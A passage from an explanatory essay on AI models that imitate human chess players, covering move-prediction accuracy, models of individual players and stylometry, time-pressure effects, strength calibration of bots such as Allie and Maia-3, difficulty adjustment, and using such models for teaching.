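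Including the openings lowered Otter's accuracy only slightly. Based on the paper's figures, leaving out the first five moves by each side would raise it to about 55.8%. That is still below Maia-3, though only a test on the same positions could settle which model is more accurate. The comparisons between versions of Otter are more informative because they all used the same positions. Adding the last 20 moves raised Otter's accuracy by 5.2 points, compared with 1.4 for the small Maia-3. Otter had more room to improve because its version without recent moves or clock times scored only 47.6%.

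### Better engines and better predictions

The architecture of Maia-3 also makes stronger engines. *Chessformer* describes a network with the same architecture, trained on Leela's self-play games instead of human ones. In matches of 2,000 games, Leela was 105 to 112 Elo points stronger with this network than with a convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in several major computer tournaments.

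The paper concludes more broadly that human compatibility and performance need not conflict, and the evidence supports this for the architecture. Predicting a person's move and finding the best move both require an accurate picture of what the pieces attack, defend and threaten, so a better way of representing the board helps with both. For example, the position-dependent bias improved prediction of human moves and added 83 Elo points to a small engine network.

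Maia-3 and Leela's network share a design, but they are separate networks and are trained separately. In a position where most club players fall into a trap, Maia-3 should predict the mistake and Leela should avoid it. Sharing a design doesn't remove that conflict or produce one system that is both superhuman and humanlike in the same game.

### Does search help?

Search made the original Maia's predictions much worse, but later results are more favourable. Allie searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, which raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 55.9%. The improvement came from players rated about 2300 and above. *Chessformer* also mentions earlier work that slightly improved predictions by adapting search to human play.

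Search probably helps most with strong players because they calculate further ahead. A policy network alone gives something like a first impression, which at high levels is often not the player's final choice. The same limitation appears in Go. KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, includes a network that predicts human moves. According to the release notes, this network's output without search is like a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and will be less accurate for the strongest amateur and professional ranks.

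Even so, the most accurate chess model, Maia-3, doesn't search. It predicted moves more accurately overall than Allie with search, and its biggest gains over earlier search-free models, up to 5 points, came at very high ratings. A better network can apparently learn to recognise many of the moves that strong players find by calculation. No published result shows whether a carefully limited search would improve Maia-3 further.

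KataGo's network also takes more than skill as input. According to *KataGo v1.15.x*, the developer's 2024 announcement, users can choose a rank or ask for professional play from any year back to 1800. In one opening position, the predictions change sharply around 2017 and 2018, when professionals began to adopt an early corner invasion after the first AlphaZero results. For ranks, the release notes give examples instead of accuracy figures. In one position, the network predicts that a player of 20 kyu, a weak amateur rank, will answer the opponent's last move nearby. In another, it predicts that a player of 9 dan, the top rank, will strike at a specific weak point, and engine analysis confirms that this is among the best moves. KataGo's *Extra Networks* suggests that teaching tools could use such predictions to skip mistakes that even a somewhat stronger player would make.

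### How accurate can a model get?

No model could reach 100%, because players with the same rating choose differently. Suppose that in some position half of all 1500-rated players castle, 30% push a pawn and 20% exchange queens. The best prediction is always castling, and it is right half the time. The highest possible accuracy over a set of positions is therefore

$$A_{\max} = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \max_a P(a \mid s, k)$$

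where *P* is the true share of players rated *k* who choose move *a* in position *s*. An obvious recapture might contribute 95% to this average and a quiet position 30%.

Researchers can't measure this ceiling directly for most of the game, because middlegame positions rarely occur twice. *Chessformer* infers it from how accuracy changes as networks grow. Larger networks help little at low ratings, where accuracy levels off at around 50%, and several times more at high ratings. The paper's explanation is that weaker players' moves are inconsistent but simple to model, while strong players' moves are more consistent but made for reasons that are harder for a network to learn. Maia-3's accuracy falls again above 2600, and the paper leaves open whether such players are less predictable or the model isn't yet good enough.

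Move-matching accuracy also ignores most of what a model predicts. In the castling example, a model that gives castling 51% and one that gives it 99% get the same score, though only the first is close to the true share. Perplexity distinguishes the two. Its lowest possible value in this position is 2.8, for a model that predicts the true shares exactly, and the overconfident model's perplexity would be much higher. The difference matters most for mistakes, which are often spread over several moves and so are seldom the top choice. Kumar S found that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders for this reason. A tool that warns players about difficult positions should therefore use the full set of probabilities.

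The ceiling also depends on what information the model receives. Suppose half of 1500-rated players attack in a certain position and half defend. With only the rating and the position, no model can do better than 50%. If a player's earlier moves reveal whether they will attack or defend, the ceiling for that position could rise to 100%. This may be why recent moves improve Maia-3's predictions most at low ratings, where play varies most. Clock times raised Otter's accuracy by a further 2.4 points, and a player's past games can also help.

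## Does predicting a person's choices capture how the person thinks?

A player's past games help a model predict that player's next move. Saying that such a model captures how the player thinks could mean three different things. The model may make the same choices as the player. Its errors may have the same causes, so that whatever makes the player err more also makes the model err more. Or it may reach its choices by the same steps.

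A chess player in a hurry might leave a rook where a bishop can take it. A model that predicts this move has matched the player's choice. If it predicts the mistake when the player has five seconds left but not when the player has five minutes, it also responds to the time pressure that caused the mistake. Even then, it may not reproduce the player's thought process, which perhaps involved looking at only one side of the board.

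Move-matching accuracy is evidence about which moves a person chooses, but claims about what causes the person's errors, or what steps lead to a move, need separate evidence. To test a claim about causes, researchers have to change one circumstance, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's errors change as people's do. To test a claim about steps, they need some record of what happens between seeing the position and choosing the move, in both the person and the model.

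### Models of a single player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, turned Maia into models of individual players by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing network on a narrower set of examples. They started from the network for 1900-rated players and trained all its layers on 80% of one player's games. Starting from a network for a different rating made little difference, but starting from random parameters made the results much worse, so even a personal model depends on what the network has learned about players in general.

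The number of games available mattered most:

| Games by the player | Accuracy of the nearest Maia network | Accuracy of the personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made predictions worse, probably because the network learned chance patterns in a small sample. Someone who plays ten games a day would need more than a year to reach 5,000. The test left out the first ten half-moves, and the personal models kept their lead late in the game, where almost every position was new, so memorised openings don't account for all of the improvement.

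*Maia4All* is a later system that needs far less data. According to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), it builds on Maia-2, which represents each rating band by a list of numbers, but gives each player their own list. A second network chooses the list's starting values by comparing a new player with a set of prototype players. Fine-tuning then adjusts these values to the player's own games. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that 20 games can be enough.

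A personal model's predictions may improve simply because it adjusts for a player being stronger or weaker than their rating suggests. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tries to separate a player's style from their strength. It freezes the parameters of Maia-3, which predicts what players of a given rating do, and adds a small network that adjusts those predictions using 32 numbers for each player. Because Maia-3 already takes the rating into account, the 32 numbers should mostly record other things, such as a preference for certain kinds of position.

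To check this, Carlson tried to predict players' average ratings from their 32 numbers. A linear formula explained only 12% of the variation in ratings among club players and 16% among players above 2500. This supports the separation, although a more complicated formula might explain more.

Personalising the model in this way starts to improve its predictions after about 60 of a player's decisions, or roughly two games, but the improvement is small. Training minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the move played. Personalisation reduced this average by 1.1% for club players, about enough to raise a typical *p* from 25% to 25.4%. The reduction was largest for the weakest players, at 1.4%, and Carlson suggests that they have the widest range of moves they might reasonably play.

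### Recognising players by their moves

Personal models can also identify people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 of their main personal models on 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. That model belonged to the right player 98% of the time, or about 95% when they left out the first ten half-moves of each game.

An advantage of 4 or 5 percentage points in accuracy is enough to identify the right model because it accumulates over many moves. Suppose a player makes 3,000 moves in 100 games, and the right model predicts 55% of them while another predicts 50%. The right model predicts about 1,650 moves correctly and the other about 1,500, and chance typically shifts each total by only about 27.

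Blunders alone identified the player 98.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that errors are not just noise, since random slips would not reveal who made them. It suggests that people have stable weaknesses, and a tutor could look for mistakes that a player's own model predicts but the general model doesn't. The tutor still wouldn't know why the player repeats those mistakes. Two players may both keep losing pieces to knight forks, one because they don't see the fork and the other because they see it but misjudge what follows.

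A model can recognise a player without being able to predict their moves. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) adapted a voice-recognition method to identify chess players. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and is trained to make lists from the same player's games more similar to each other than to lists from other players' games. To identify someone, the method averages the lists from 100 of their games and finds the known player with the closest average. The researchers call the task behavioural stylometry, after the study of writing style to identify authors.

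The method identified the right player from 2,844 candidates 98% of the time using full games, and 86% of the time without the first 15 moves of each game. It worked equally well for players whose games it had not trained on. It reached 93% among players with ratings close to 1900, so it was not mainly sorting people by strength. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, where a random guess would almost never be right, and to 31% for a group of very strong players unlike those in the training data. The network is very good at telling people apart, but it contains no account of how any of them choose a move.

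These methods threaten the privacy of players who use a second account to try out ideas or avoid attention. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that someone could link the two accounts from public games alone. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers split one player's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn, the two sets looked as different as games by two people.

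Move timing can also help identify players, so a player who wanted to stay anonymous would have to disguise their timing as well as their openings. In *Fingerprinting Chess Players by Their Move Timings*, Healey (2026) trained a small model only on how long players took over each move. Given 20 three-minute games by one player, the model picked the right person out of 1,490 titled players 34.1% of the time.

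A model of a named person creates other risks. An opponent could practise against it before a match without the person's knowledge, and a cheat could use it to make computer-chosen moves look human. The stylometry researchers warn that the same approach could work on records of driving or of people's movements, where exposure could do more damage than in chess.

### Thinking time and time pressure

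Unlike the moves alone, chess clock records show roughly how long each decision took and how much time the player had left. Time pressure is a known cause of error, and it varies within every game.

Allie, the model that treats a game as a sequence of moves, also predicts how many seconds a person will spend on the next one. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.697 between predicted and actual times, so the predictions account for about half of the variation. Allie tends to underestimate the time, probably because most moves in blitz take under five seconds. But people who played against it complained that it sometimes paused for a long time when only one move made sense.

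How long a chess player takes depends on the move they choose as well as on the position. Someone who recaptures a piece usually does so at once, while someone who sacrifices a piece in the same position has probably thought about it. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) built a model that predicts a separate time for each possible move. Its average error was 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 when they removed the part that depends on the move.

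Otter, Kumar S's model, uses the clock to predict moves. It measures the time remaining as a fraction of the starting time, so five minutes left out of ten counts the same as seven and a half out of fifteen. A small network combines this fraction with the time added after each move, and the result influences which parts of the board get most weight. Including this information and the type of game gave a 2.4-point gain, which was similar at every rating level. This shows time helps predict choices, but an average over all positions can't show whether the model errs more as time runs out.

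Dziwniel and Lu trained two models with the architecture of Maia-3. One received both players' clocks, the type of game and the time taken over recent moves, while the other received no information about time. They took real positions in which a player had less than 5% of the starting time left, drew moves from each model's probabilities, and counted the blunders. Finally, they repeated the test with the first model but replaced the real timing information with that of a player who had plenty of time.

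| Who chose the moves | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| The people in the games | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Same model with a false, comfortable clock | 9.0% |
| Model without a clock | 9.5% |

The board was the same in every row, so the difference between 11.4% and 9.0% comes entirely from the timing information. In another sample, the model's blunder rate rose steadily from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. A model that isn't given the remaining time learns an average of calm and hurried play, so it plays slightly too badly when there is plenty of time and too well when there isn't.

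Timing information also helped a larger version of the model outperform Maia-3, which was trained only on blitz and on positions from before either player ran short of time. The larger version led by 0.4 points under Maia-3's own test conditions and by 4.9 points in severe time trouble. When Dziwniel and Lu replaced the timing information with that from unrelated positions, most of the lead in time trouble disappeared.

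This is the best evidence so far that a human-move predictor can respond to a cause of human error, but nobody gave the same people the same positions with more time. Players who get into time trouble may differ from those who don't, or may have found that game harder, and the model could have learned to associate a low clock with these differences. The 9.0% is therefore an untested prediction of how often those players would have blundered with more time. Researchers could check it by giving people identical positions with randomly assigned time limits. Dziwniel and Lu caution that their results describe models fitted to Lichess data, not human behaviour.

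The model's steps also differ from a person's. A hurried player blunders because there is no time to check the move. The network does the same amount of calculation whether its input shows two seconds or two minutes on the clock, but with less time it assigns higher probabilities to worse moves. Allie is a little closer to a person in this respect because its search varies in length.

### What happens before the move

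Psychologists have long argued over how much chess skill depends on recognising good moves and how much on calculating their consequences. According to Carlson, Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to perception. Maia-3 never looks ahead, so it relies on something like recognition alone, and the human moves it fails to predict might indicate where people calculate.

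Carlson tested this by having Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and training a small network to revise their probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, move-prediction accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Almost all of the improvement disappeared when Carlson trained an otherwise identical network without the evaluations. The evaluations helped most in positions where Maia-3's top choice lost to a tactic that the player had avoided.

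Carlson concludes that the evaluations stand in for the player's own calculation. In Go, search improved predictions for professionals but not for amateurs, which supports this conclusion. The improvement appeared even in games from 2014 and 2015, before players could have learned the moves from superhuman programs. However, strong players might also recognise some of these tactics at sight, because they have seen patterns that Maia-3 has not learned well.

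The engine evaluations can't show how a player calculates either. Carlson replaced Stockfish with Leela, which searches very differently, and predictions for players rated between 2800 and 3000 improved by almost the same amount. The evaluations apparently help because they identify which moves fail, regardless of how the engine finds them.

Another approach is to look inside the network. *Chessformer* breaks Maia-3's internal activity into 8,192 features, each active in only some positions. The researchers looked at the positions that activate a feature most strongly. Because Maia-3 processes the board square by square, they could also see where on the board the activity occurred. Many features corresponded to familiar tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. These features were most active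 on the squares involved in the tactic. Some features made no sense from the positions alone but became clear once the researchers knew which squares to look at.

So Maia-3 represents some concepts that chess players talk about, but this isn't evidence that it reasons as they do. Any network that plays or predicts chess well has to detect forks, because forks decide games. *Chessformer* mentions earlier research that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which never saw a human game. The analysis also shows only when a feature is active, not what it does. Researchers would have to switch off the fork feature and see whether the predicted moves change to find out what it does.

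Comparing the network's features across ratings would reveal more about human error. Suppose Maia-3 correctly predicts that a 1000-rated player will overlook a fork. When the rating is set to 1000, the fork feature might be inactive, as if the player hadn't seen the fork, or it might be active but have no influence on the move. The prediction would be the same in both cases. Even if the comparison showed which had happened, the result would describe only the network until someone compared it with evidence from people, such as their eye movements or what they say when thinking aloud. *Chessformer* calls its findings preliminary.

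### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have had the same argument about Centaur, a much broader model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected data from 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. The experiments covered topics such as gambling, memory and learning by trial and error. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict the participants' choices, including their mistakes.

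Centaur predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than the original Llama did and, in almost every experiment, better than specialised models that psychologists had designed for the task. Its advantage held when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task, added a third option to a two-option task, or tested it on logical reasoning, which was missing from its training data. Fine-tuning also made its internal activity a better predictor of people's brain activity. Binz and colleagues took these results as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

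The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. They tested Centaur in conditions where human limits should show. People can usually repeat back about seven digits, but Centaur could recall 256. In a reaction-time test, they could get it to give times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. Centaur had matched human choices within the range of the experiments without having the limits that help to produce them.

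Another criticism is that Centaur is normally given a participant's first 49 real choices when it predicts the fiftieth. Namazova and colleagues argue in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that a simulated participant must instead produce a whole session, with each of its own choices affecting what comes next. They found that when Centaur did this, its behaviour diverged from people's. Move-matching tests in chess have the same weakness, because every test position comes from a real game. A model that predicts each move of such a game fairly well may still, when it plays a whole game itself, drift into positions that people rarely reach.

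The Centaur paper responds to the charge that prediction explains nothing by showing how a good predictor can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. Binz and colleagues had another language model suggest a strategy that people might be following, and turned it into a simple formula. The formula predicted choices less well than Centaur, so they examined the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed. These suggested that people combined two rules of thumb instead of switching between them. A revised formula predicted choices about as well as Centaur and was still easy to read.

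This is a reasonable use of a model that nobody fully understands, and it doesn't require the model to think like a person. The explanation is in the formula, and Centaur showed that some of the choices the formula had missed were predictable. Maia could do the same for theories of chess error. If a theory treats a blunder as a random slip but Maia predicts that half of all 1500-rated players will make it, the theory has left something out.

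## How can a system match its strength to the person it faces?

A model that predicts the moves of 1500-rated players as well as any other model may still be much too strong or too weak an opponent for them. Strength calibration is how closely a system's actual results match the rating it imitates, and it depends on how the system turns predicted probabilities into moves. The simplest methods are to play the most likely move every time, which tends to make the system too strong, or to pick a move at random in proportion to the probabilities, which can make it too weak.

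### From predictions to moves

Like the original Maia networks, a program that always plays the most common move leaves out mistakes that are spread over several moves. Suppose a game contains ten positions in which 55% of 1300-rated players find the sound move and the other 45% divide evenly among three mistakes. These players would make 4.5 mistakes on average, while the program would make none. The program makes a mistake only when that mistake is more common than any other move, and then it makes it every time.

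*Transcendence* (2024) describes a network trained only on games by players rated 1000 or lower, which performed at about 1500 when it nearly always played its top choice. A similar network trained on players rated up to 1500 gained little. Playing the top choice works like a majority vote, which cancels out individual players' errors. This helps more with weak players because they are less consistent, as *UniMaia* (2026), which introduces a chess model that takes written instructions, also reports.

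Drawing moves at random from the predicted probabilities brings back the scattered mistakes. If the probabilities were exactly right, the program would err as often as people do in every position. But they are never exactly right, and even a little too much probability on blunders adds up over a game. In an extreme example from Marcus, a model that puts 95% on the right move and 5% on weird blunders will average two such blunders in a 40-move game, and only 13% of its games will contain none. Even at 1% a move, a third of its games will contain at least one.

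Such blunders can remain after training because they hardly affect the usual measures. If a model spreads 1% of its probability over absurd moves, its top choice stays the same, so its move-matching accuracy doesn't change. The average of −log *p*, which training minimises, rises by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 1.3 for the best current models.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) suggests how much a system's strength can depend on the way it picks moves. It rates one chess network at 2268 when the network plays its top move and at 1367 when it picks moves at random according to its probabilities. The 900-point difference is only a rough guide, because the ratings come from separate tournaments and the network wasn't built to imitate people.

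One compromise is to draw moves but favour the likely ones, by raising each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is called the temperature, and rescaling. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and as τ approaches 0 the program always plays its top choice. In the example above, with each mistake at 15%, a temperature of 0.5 cuts an odd blunder from 1% to about 0.03%, but it also cuts the total for the ordinary mistakes from 45% to 18%. Temperature can't separate the two kinds of error, because it adjusts moves only by how likely they are.

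Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, uses an engine to separate them. Hanna built models of eight elite grandmasters and had them play each other, starting from a network that had first learned from players of all levels. The program keeps the five most likely moves and has Stockfish estimate how many centipawns, *c*, each one gives up compared with the best of the five. It then adjusts the probabilities:

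$$q_i \propto p_i \, e^{-2c_i/100}$$

A slip of 20 centipawns keeps 67% of its weight, while a blunder of 300 keeps 0.25%. This does little harm in a model of grandmasters, who seldom give away a piece. In a model of club players, it would erase the mistakes the model is meant to reproduce. If half of the club players fall into a trap that loses 300 centipawns and the rest play the best move, the adjusted program would fall into it about once in 400 tries.

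### Allie's adaptive search

Zhang and colleagues wanted Allie to match strong players without help from an engine, so they let it look ahead using only what it has learned from human games. It looks further where a person would think for longer.

Allie sets its own rating to the opponent's and, before each move, predicts how many seconds a person of that strength would spend on it. The predicted time *t* determines the number of continuations that Allie will simulate:

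$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t \rfloor$$

The constant *c* is set so that *N* averages 50. If *c* were 12, for example, a recapture that should take one second would get 12 simulations, and a sacrifice that should take 15 seconds would get 180. Zhang and colleagues reason that people calculate more deeply in critical positions, so a model of them should too. Blitz games are also too fast for the thousands of simulations that AlphaZero runs on every move.

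The simulations work much as they do in AlphaZero, and the average of the results they predict gives every candidate move a value *Q*. The search then approximates the set of move probabilities π that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\pi(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$$

The first term rewards moves that turn out well. The second is a penalty that grows as π moves away from *p*, Allie's original prediction of what people would play. A move that gives away a piece loses probability because its value is low, but a brilliant move that hardly anyone would consider gains little. In ordinary tree search, λ shrinks as the number of simulations grows, so a long search would increasingly favour the strongest move. Allie holds λ constant, so more simulations make the values more accurate without weakening the penalty for departing from human play.

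To test calibration, Zhang and colleagues put five systems on Lichess, where the systems played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. The researchers sorted the games into 200-point bands by the person's rating and worked out from the scores how strongly each system had performed in each band. The gap is the difference between that figure and the opponents' average rating.

| System | Mean gap | Largest gap | Strength against 1100-rated players | Strength against 2500-rated players |
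|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (nearest network) | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, drawing moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 simulations every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

By the Elo formula, a gap of 49 points means the stronger side scores 57%, so most of these games were close to even. The improvement came against strong players. Without search, Allie scored only 11% against players rated above 2400. Losing a piece for nothing usually decides a game at that level, whereas weak opponents may fail to take the piece or may soon lose one themselves. Against 1100-rated players, sampling moves without search matched their strength more closely than adaptive search, which played nearly 100 points too well.

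The fifth system always played its top move and imitated a 2500-rated player against everyone. It performed at only 2260 against opponents actually rated 2500. Always playing the top move removes scattered human errors, but the network still misses tactics that it would have to look ahead to find. This version provides little evidence on whether to sample moves or always play the top one, because its rating setting was different too.

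Chance accounts for part of these gaps. If the games were split equally among the systems and spread evenly over the bands, each system played about 190 games per band, and chance would typically shift its measured strength in a band by about 25 points. The difference of nearly 400 points against the strongest players is far too large to be chance, but the lead of adaptive search over fixed search is less certain.

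The opponents were also unusual because they had to seek Allie out. Lichess's ordinary matchmaking doesn't pair bots with people, as *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* points out about another program. Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above equivalent FIDE ratings, according to a guess in the same post. The grandmaster title requires a FIDE rating of 2500, so matching 2500-rated players on Lichess is probably some way below the grandmaster strength Zhang and colleagues attribute to Allie.

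Of the players who answered an optional survey after each game, 28.9% strongly agreed that Allie was humanlike, compared with 24.8% for Maia. Allie had a larger lead on enjoyment, at 38.6% to 27.5%. One player rated 2038, who faced the version without search, complained that a dropped piece "seemed to come out of nowhere". Several others mentioned late blunders. All the players knew that their opponent was a bot, which may have affected their answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test in which players don't know whether they are facing a bot.

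### Equal predictors, unequal opponents

Marcus's October 2026 comparison covers the newest models: Maia-3, Chessbook-1 and a second version of Allie. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and sells it as part of the chess-training site Chessbook, so he had an interest in the outcome. The test positions came from Lichess games played in September 2026, after the training data of all three models ended.

On 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, the models were practically tied. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the moves, and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%. For strength calibration, Marcus graded them on a scale from 0 to 100:

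| Model | Parameters | Blitz accuracy | Grade for matching strength | Grade for play in time scrambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessbook-1 | 199 million | 57.3% | 81 | 84 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.3% | 56 | 57 |
| Allie 2.0 | 5.6 billion | 57.5% | 48 | 99 |

According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, and the strength of Allie 2.0 drifts at both ends of the scale. This may be partly because Maia-3 learned only from calmer play, while people's ratings also reflect the blunders they make in the last ten seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, because Allie 2.0 gets the best grade for time scrambles and the worst for strength.

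The grades are Marcus's own and aren't rating gaps, so they can't be compared with the original Allie's 49-point gap. The developers offer little to check them against. *Allie the Chess Bot*, the documentation for the original model, describes version 2 as faster, significantly better and able to play at all time controls, but gives no figures for its strength and doesn't mention whether it still searches. An independent test against people would be better evidence than either account. Still, the central finding is credible even from an interested party, because it agrees with what Zhang and colleagues found in 2024, that search barely changed Allie's accuracy but greatly improved its results against strong players.

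If a bot performs at 1500 when set to 1300, its owner can easily relabel it by lowering the setting used for 1300-rated opponents until the scores are even. But the bot will then imitate weaker players than the person asked for, so its mistakes will be the wrong ones for practice. Weakened engines have a more severe form of this problem. Relabelling also fails if even the highest setting is too weak for the opponent.

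### Adjusting difficulty during play

Chess bots normally play at a level fixed before the game starts, but many video games adjust their difficulty during play, a technique designers call dynamic difficulty adjustment. Robin Hunicke's *The Case for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (2005) tested a system called Hamlet in a shooting game. Hamlet tracked the damage a player was taking to estimate their chance of dying soon, and supplied extra health when that chance became too high. In a small trial, players with this help died less often and mostly didn't notice it.

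Later trials were much larger and often had a commercial aim. In *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), Su Xue and colleagues at Electronic Arts modelled a player's progress through a puzzle game as a series of states, each with some probability that the player would give up. The system chose the difficulties that maximised expected playing time. Engagement rose by up to 9%, with no clear effect on revenue. This is good evidence that adjusting difficulty can hold people's attention, but a system that maximises playing time won't necessarily produce an even contest or teach the player anything.

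Rated puzzles are a simpler way to adjust difficulty. Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle. When the player succeeds, their puzzle rating rises and the puzzle's rating falls. Players can ask for puzzles near their own rating or for ones 300 or 600 points easier or harder. By the Elo formula, a player has a 50% chance of solving a puzzle at their own rating, an 85% chance if it is 300 points easier, and a 97% chance if it is 600 points easier.

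Puzzles that someone has a 50% chance of solving are best for measuring their strength, because the result is hardest to predict. They may not be best for learning.

### The 85% rule

Robert Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for Optimal Learning*, derived a best success rate for a simple kind of learner. The learner repeatedly chooses between two answers. Each problem gives a signal of size Δ in favour of the right answer, and easier problems have a larger Δ. The learner perceives this signal with random noise and errs when the noise outweighs it. If β is the learner's precision (one divided by the standard deviation of the noise), the error rate is

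$$ER = \Phi(-\beta\Delta)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Learning means raising β. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner improves by gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, so the speed of learning depends on how steeply errors fall as β rises:

$$-\frac{\partial ER}{\partial \beta} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-\beta^2\Delta^2/2}$$

The expression is near zero when a problem is very hard, because Δ is near zero and extra precision barely helps. It is also near zero when a problem is very easy, because the exponential is near zero and the learner would have been right anyway. It peaks at Δ = 1/β, where the error rate is Φ(−1), or about 16%, and the success rate is about 84%.

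The best Δ shrinks as the learner improves, so keeping the success rate constant requires progressively harder problems. With this adjustment, precision grows with the square root of the number of trials. At a fixed difficulty it grows far more slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

The best success rate depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. It is 82% for Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than normal noise, and 75% for Cauchy noise, which produces even more extreme ones. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the rule in simulations, using artificial neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion. The simulations did not test the rule on people learning a complicated skill, who might get bored, give up, or learn a great deal from one failure.

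Research on training language models has since favoured a success rate of 50%. In *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, Thomas Foster and Jakob Foerster (2025) gave priority to questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. They ranked questions by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate, and this is highest at 50%. The method improved training on several sets of problems. This shows that 85% isn't the best rate for all learning, but it doesn't refute Wilson's derivation, because these models have to construct a whole answer and learn only whether it was correct.

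The rule applies to single decisions with immediate feedback, so it doesn't imply that a chess player should win 85% of games. Someone who loses half their games to an equal opponent may still get 85% of their moves right. Applying the rule to chess would also require deciding what counts as one problem and as success, which the theory doesn't specify.

### Does hidden adjustment deceive players?

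A player who wins because the game secretly became easier is misled about their own ability. Secrecy also makes players suspect hidden adjustment in games that may not use it. In 2020, three players sued Electronic Arts, alleging that hidden difficulty adjustment in its FIFA football games pushed people to buy packs of virtual players. The company denied using it in those games, and the plaintiffs dropped the case in 2021.

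*The Placebo Effect in Digital Games* (2015), by Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns, suggests that adjustment can still be fun when people know about it, contrary to the usual defence of secrecy. Denisova and Cairns told some players of a survival game that it would adapt to them, although it didn't, and those players felt more immersed than the rest. But players may find it easier to accept that a game adapts in general than that it has just let them win.

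Adjusting a system's strength can slow learning if it happens during a game. Suppose a chess bot plays worse whenever it gets ahead. A student makes an unsound sacrifice, the bot gives back a piece, and the student wins and concludes that the sacrifice was good. A bot that keeps the same rating throughout the game avoids this false feedback because it punishes the sacrifice about as often as a person of that rating would. It can still move up a level between games as the student improves. The student will keep winning about half the time, so the bot should show its current rating to make the progress visible.

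## Does knowing how learners err make AI a better teacher?

A well-matched opponent gives a student close games but doesn't explain what to do differently. To explain that, a teacher needs to know which mistake the student is likely to make next and which better move they could realistically have found. An engine's analysis contains neither. Tang and colleagues observe that players who compare their moves with an engine's can easily see how a near-perfect player would have done better, but struggle to see how they could have done so themselves. Ashton Anderson, who leads the Maia project, argues in Byteside's *New chess AI makes mistakes like a regular player* (2021) that Maia can fill this gap. Because it has learned which mistakes are typical of each level, it can indicate which ones a player should work on and which to leave for later.

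### An engine's verdict beside human moves

Consider a common type of position, in which a pawn looks free but isn't. White can take the pawn with the queen, which then gets trapped. White can also castle, which is sound, or sacrifice a knight to start a winning attack. The figures below are invented, but they are the kind that an engine and a human-move predictor would supply:

| Move | Chance of winning (engine) | Players rated 1100 who choose it | Players rated 1900 who choose it |
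|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the knight | 80% | 2% | 12% |
| Castle | 62% | 38% | 78% |
| Take the pawn | 25% | 60% | 10% |

The columns other than the engine's suggest different lessons for different players. By the engine's column alone, everyone should learn the sacrifice, and castling is an 18-point mistake. The 1100-rated players have an average winning chance of 40%. If those who take the pawn learned to castle instead, the average would rise by 22 points. If those who castle learned to sacrifice, it would rise by only 7, even if they followed up perfectly. The 1900-rated players would gain more from finding the sacrifice (14 points) than from avoiding the pawn (4 points).

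The project's website offers tools for this kind of comparison. Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025) describes a Moves by Rating graph, which shows how likely players at each level are to choose each move. A Blunder Meter shows how often players at a chosen rating would make good, acceptable and bad moves, and a Move Map plots the popularity of moves alongside the engine's assessment. Users can also practise an opening by playing on from its final position against a chosen Maia model. They then get feedback on their critical decisions and an estimate of the rating they played at.

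These tools depend on predictions that change sensibly from one rating to the next, which is why Tang and colleagues emphasize coherence. But even perfect predictions would compare different players at different ratings, not the same players as they improve. Many 1100-rated players never reach 1900, and those who do may not learn things in the order the graph suggests. A mistake that becomes rare at higher ratings is therefore only a reasonable guess at what to teach next.

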